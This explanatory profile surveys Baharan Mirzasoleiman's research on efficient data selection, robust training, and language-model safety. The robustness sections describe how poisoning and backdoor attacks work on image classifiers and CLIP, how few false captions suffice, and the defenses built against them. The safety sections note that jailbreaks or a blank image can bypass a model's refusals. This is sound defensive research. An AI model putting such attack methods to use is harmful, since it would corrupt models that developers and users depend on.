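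Data selection for language models has a similar problem. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that choosing instruction data can take more resources than fine-tuning on all of it, for marginal gains. Mirzasoleiman's group has reported similar results for other people's methods. The S2L paper calls random selection "a surprisingly strong baseline", and none of the methods it compared with S2L beat random selection with 30,000 examples. Naharas and colleagues say that no earlier method for vision-language models consistently beat random selection across subset sizes.

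The group has responded by reducing the computation that selection requires and counting it in the results. CREST and CoLM both avoid scanning the full dataset, as Liu and Han recommend. CoLM is the group's best answer to the objection, because its batches of 64 beat random batches of 128 by four points and took less time, including selection. S2L beat random selection by about three points on Phi-2 with the same number of training steps, but it also required training the small model.

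The case for XMAS is less clear. It beat random selection by at least 2% on Vision-Flan at every size tested. But on LLaVA-665k, training on a random 84% of the data would take the same amount of time as using XMAS and might work as well as the half it chose. All of these favorable results come from the group itself, and Liu and Han's benchmark did not include CREST, S2L, CoLM or XMAS.

### Energy, cost and access

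Mirzasoleiman's public case for this research, set out in UCLA Computer Science's announcement of her Okawa grant, is that training on less data saves energy and money and lets smaller organizations take part. According to the announcement, one "training iteration" of GPT-3 used about 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and released 502 metric tons of carbon dioxide, as much as 112 gasoline cars release in a year. An iteration normally means a single update of the parameters, so this must refer to a complete training run. The emissions and car figures are consistent, at about 4.5 tons per car, but the announcement gives no source for any of these numbers.

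It also cites unnamed projections that by 2032 a single training run could cost more than 1% of US GDP, or about $300 billion today. In the CREST paper, she and her students point to another environmental harm, the electronic waste from specialized hardware that soon becomes obsolete.

Her results support the argument about access better than the one about energy. The GPT-3 figures are for pretraining, while the savings her group has shown for language models are mostly in fine-tuning, which uses far less energy. But a small company or a hospital is likely to be fine-tuning, and whether it can often depends on memory. Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments on four graphics processors, and a method that needs 45% less memory lets people use cheaper machines. Training on a random subset saves as much energy as training on a chosen one of the same size, so careful selection helps only if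 it allows a subset small enough to make up for the energy spent choosing it.

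## What has her group done on robustness and AI safety?

Mirzasoleiman's group has developed ways to train good models on data that contain wrong labels, deliberate tampering or misleading patterns. Several of these methods compare gradients, as CRAIG does, to find bad examples. The methods do well in the group's own tests, though mostly on small datasets. Since 2025, her students have also worked on the safety of language models.

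### Wrong labels

A large network can memorize even random labels, so wrong ones make it worse at classifying new images. Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020), in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*, introduced CRUST, which tries to train on the correctly labeled examples without being told which they are. Correctly labeled pictures of cats have similar gradients, so they form clusters. A truck, a ship and a frog that all carry the label "cat" each pull the parameters in a different direction, so their gradients are scattered. CRUST repeats four steps throughout training:

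1. Sort the examples into classes by the network's current predictions, not by the given labels.
2. In each class, choose and weight the examples with the most central gradients, in the same way as CRAIG.
3. Blend each chosen example with a random one from its cluster, mixing both the pictures and the labels. A wrong label that slips through then does less harm.
4. Train on the blends.

CRUST's best-known result is on mini WebVision, a set of 66,000 images from Google in 50 classes, with unreliable labels. In the full WebVision collection, the share of wrong labels ranges from 0.5% to 88%, depending on the class. CRUST trained on half of the images at a time and reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for INCV, the best earlier method in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels changed at random, CRUST reached 58.3% and INCV reached 52.3%.

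Choosing central examples accounts for only part of this advantage. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, the simplest version of CRUST scored 84.9%, about the same as INCV's 84.8%. Blending and sorting by predictions raised that to 86.3%. Users also need to know roughly how many labels are wrong. In the same test, subsets of 50% did better than subsets of 70%, which were bound to include many wrong labels, and subsets of 30%, which were too small.

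Mirzasoleiman and colleagues proved that a network trained on the chosen examples learns to classify all of them correctly, even if a few have wrong labels. But with ten classes, the theorem holds only if fewer than about 3% of the chosen labels are wrong. If 80% of all labels are wrong, at least 60% of the labels in any half of the data are wrong, so the theorem does not explain CRUST's success in the hardest test.

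### Images altered on purpose

An attacker can also make tiny changes to about 1% of the training images so that the trained model misclassifies one target picture. The altered images look normal and have the right labels, so people checking the data would not notice them. The attack works because the gradients of the altered images push the model toward the wrong answer for the target picture.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that only a few of the altered images in a poisoning attack make it work when a network trains from scratch. In one test on CIFAR-10, 8% of the 500 altered images were enough for the attack to succeed, and without them the other 92% had no effect. A tiny change rarely gives an image the gradient the attacker needs. When it does, the image's gradient moves away from those of the rest of its class. It also ends up far from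 the gradients of the other effective images, because each started from a different picture.

Their defense, EPIC, drops these isolated images. After some ordinary training, it regularly chooses central examples in each class with the greedy algorithm and matches every other example to the nearest of these. The greedy algorithm also picks isolated examples, because nothing else can represent them. EPIC removes a chosen example from the training data if no other example is matched to it.

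On 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. A milder setting let 2.3% of attacks through and kept accuracy at 92.5%. Some of the accuracy loss probably comes from dropping unusual but genuine images, whose gradients can also be isolated. EPIC would also miss harmful images that formed their own cluster. Yang and colleagues argue that such images would be hard to make, but leave part of the question to future work.

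Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, kept every image and disturbed the tampering instead. The attacker's changes have to be very precise, so further small changes can ruin them. The defense adds two kinds of noise to each training image:

- "Friendly" noise is the largest change, within a limit, that hardly affects the network's prediction. The defense calculates it once for each image, early in training.
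- Random noise is different every time the network sees the image, so an attacker can't plan for it.

Against a stronger version of the same attack, friendly noise and random noise together cut the success rate from 75% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the best earlier defense. However, one kind of random noise did just as well alone at double strength, with no successful attacks and 91.6% accuracy. Adding friendly noise to the other two kinds raised accuracy by about two points. These percentages come from only 20 poisoned datasets, so each successful attack adds five points to the success rate.

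The noise defense is much weaker when developers retrain only the last layer of an existing network. Attacks that had always succeeded still worked 30% to 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. EPIC did better in this setting, cutting the success rate of a weaker version of one of these attacks from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

Some backdoor attacks, which make a model err whenever a chosen trigger appears in a picture, also still succeed against both defenses. EPIC cut the success rate of one such attack from 79% to 12%, and the noise defense cut it from 83% to 22%. When the attack was adapted to the noise defense, its success rate rose to about 31%, but the increase was within the margin of error.

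### False captions: RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP turns each image and caption into a list of numbers, called a representation, and training makes the representations of an image and its caption similar. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest.

Nobody can check 400 million captions, and even a few false ones can do harm. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis showed that false captions on 0.0001% of the data, or three pairs in a dataset of 3 million, can be enough to make a model trained on captioned images misclassify a chosen image. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers need to alter about 1% of the data.

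Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) proposed RoCLIP in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of random captions and, on every third pass through the data, trains each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A photograph of a cat will usually get another caption about cats. A photograph of a deer with a false caption about trucks will probably get one about deer or something unrelated, which weakens the false link between the photograph and trucks.

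They tested RoCLIP on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a web dataset of about 3 million pairs. The data included 50 false captions for each of 16 target images. The attack succeeded on 15 of the 16 images without a defense and on two with RoCLIP. RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 78% to 0%.

RoCLIP also crops and recolors images and replaces words with synonyms, and these variations provide much of its protection. In a smaller test, they cut the attack success rate from 75% to 12.5% without the pool. Adding the pool stopped the remaining attacks but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1%.

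Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, tried to avoid this loss with SafeCLIP, which separates suspicious pairs before the model can learn from them. In ordinary CLIP training, false pairs look just like genuine ones after a single pass. SafeCLIP works in five steps:

1. Train on images and captions separately for five passes. Pictures of cats move close to other pictures of cats, and captions about planes move close to other captions about planes. The model does not yet link any image to its caption, so a false caption can't do any harm.
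2. Train once on all the pairs in the usual way, but with steps about a hundredth of the normal size. This is enough to link the large groups, such as cat pictures and cat captions. A cat picture with a caption about planes stays far from its caption.
3. Measure how similar each image is to its caption, and fit two bell curves to the results. Pairs that belong to the higher curve with a probability above 90% are "safe", and the rest are "risky". With a million pairs, about 11% were safe at first, and they included a handful at most of the 500 false pairs.
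4. Train on the safe pairs in the usual way. For the risky pairs, keep training on images and captions separately, so that the model still learns something from them.
5. After each pass, measure the similarities again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data. A false pair that got in can drop out again. After 64 passes, the safe set contained 80% of the data.

The team compared the two defenses with false captions in 0.05% of the pairs. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

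| Training data | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million pairs from CC3M | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| All of CC3M | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| MSCOCO | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

SafeCLIP also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from as high as 100% to 5% or less. On ten image classification tasks, it was on average slightly more accurate than ordinary CLIP, while RoCLIP was 8 to 10 points less accurate. This comparison used a stricter setting of RoCLIP and trained it for half as many passes, because longer training makes it more vulnerable. SafeCLIP made training about 30% longer.

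SafeCLIP can't separate false pairs from true ones when too many captions are false. On the million pairs, one of the 16 attacks succeeded when 0.1% of the captions were false, and at 0.5% the method could no longer pick out most of the false pairs. In a dataset as large as CLIP's, though, 0.5% would mean 2 million false captions, which few attackers could place. A more important limit is that the largest test used less than 1% as much data as CLIP learned from. All these results also come from the group's own tests.

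### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass, can mislead a model even when every label is right and nobody has tampered with the data. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan, Dziugaite and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proved that, early in training, they give distinctly different outputs for examples with the misleading feature and examples without it. The paper's method, SPARE, uses this difference to separate the examples into groups, then shows the network the rare ones, such as cows on beaches, more often. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 21.1% over the best earlier methods and was up to 12 times faster. But it depends on the network learning the misleading feature early. The comparison of more than 5,000 models that Siddharth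 Joshi led found that methods of this kind struggle when the network learns the feature late.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this now by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. They found that the strong model can outperform its supervisor. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) examines which of the supervisor's mistakes the strong model copies. A Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI helped fund the work, and Yihao Xue received a grant from the same program in 2024.

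According to their theory, the strong model copies the weak model's mistakes about things that the weak model can't represent well but the strong model can. Suppose the right answer for each example is a number, and the weak model's answer is 0.6 times that number plus unrelated noise. The strong model's main features contain the right number but not the noise. After training on the weak model's answers, it gives 0.6 times the right number on new examples, so it drops the noise but copies the tendency to answer too low. With suitable scaling, the weak model's average squared error on new examples is 0.4 and the strong model's is 0.4², or 0.16, even though the strong model matches the weak model's answers almost perfectly in training.

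Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman turned this into a measure that needs no right answers, ‖Pₛ(I − P_w)‖. P_w keeps what the weak model represents well, I − P_w keeps the rest, and Pₛ keeps what the strong model represents well. A larger value means that the weak model can pass on more of its mistakes. They tested it in three ways:

- 150 small models supervised a larger one in predicting properties of molecules.
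- 22 language models that turn text into representations supervised a stronger one on two sets of questions about ethics.
- 28 language models supervised Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension.

The last two tests cover the paper's 52 language models. In all three tests, the measure closely tracked the strong model's error. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, it tracked that error much better than the size of their representations did.

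The measure could help developers choose which model should supervise another. It would be much harder to apply to human supervisors, because it requires the supervisor's internal representations, which researchers can read from a model but not from a person. Each test used only one strong model, so the results are better evidence about how to choose a supervisor than about which strong models are easy to supervise.

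### Teaching models to refuse

Language models often become less safe when they are trained to reason step by step. Developers can fine-tune them to refuse harmful requests, but this tends to make their reasoning worse, a side effect known as the "safety tax". In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that LoRA, a common way to fine-tune models with fewer computing resources, largely avoids this side effect.

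A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number independently. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, BA. The smaller dimension of B and A is called the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so changing a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix means adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Earlier research had found that only one or a few directions inside a model control whether it refuses a request, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that ordinary fine-tuning damages reasoning by changing much more than it needs to.

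They fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Another model then judged their answers to new harmful requests, including 310 from a standard test. With LoRA, the models were about as safe as after ordinary fine-tuning, and their scores in math, science and programming stayed close to the originals. Some scores fell slightly, such as the largest model's in programming, while the smallest model improved. LoRA with rank 1 was enough, and changing only the middle 16 of the largest model's 48 layers worked almost as well as changing all of them.

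Their theory explains when this should work. In a simplified linear model, using a higher rank than the new task needs damages the old skill by at most about

extra rank ÷ number of directions the old skill uses,

as a share of the error from answering zero every time. If the old skill uses about 118 directions, one extra rank does less than 1% damage. If it uses 1.2, the damage can reach 83%. Reasoning probably uses many directions, which would explain why it survives. LoRA did not give a good balance between safety and usefulness in a small model trained to follow instructions but not to reason. This fits the theory, though the model also differed in size.

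Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They consider jailbreaks a problem for other defenses, such as filters, to handle. Good scores in math and programming also don't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Refusals can also fail when a model takes images as well as text. Such models usually contain a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, but adding even a blank picture can make them answer. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) found that models with a larger gap between their representations of images and of text were less safe. The gap appears when a model first learns to connect images with text, and later fine-tuning does not remove it.

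They therefore added a penalty for the gap to this first stage of training. In tests on three models, the penalty cut the rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% without making the models less capable. When combined with existing defenses, it cut the rate by up to a further 18.2%. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that the gap causes some of the unsafe answers. But developers would have to repeat the first stage of training to use the method on an existing model.

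### Public statements on safety

Mirzasoleiman's public statements about safety are mostly about bad data in systems where errors can injure people. In the CRUST paper, she and her co-authors wrote that wrong labels keep deep networks from being used in aircraft, autonomous cars and medical devices, and that most existing remedies came with no guarantees. They expected no social or ethical disadvantages from their work. In the EPIC paper, she and her students called data poisoning "arguably one of the most concerning threats" to deep learning in such systems.

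In their joint paper, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman expect that people will inevitably be the weak supervisors of advanced AI. They call weak-to-strong generalization a crucial problem for aligning superhuman systems, that is, making them act as people intend. Mirzasoleiman does not appear to have commented publicly on AI regulation or on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.
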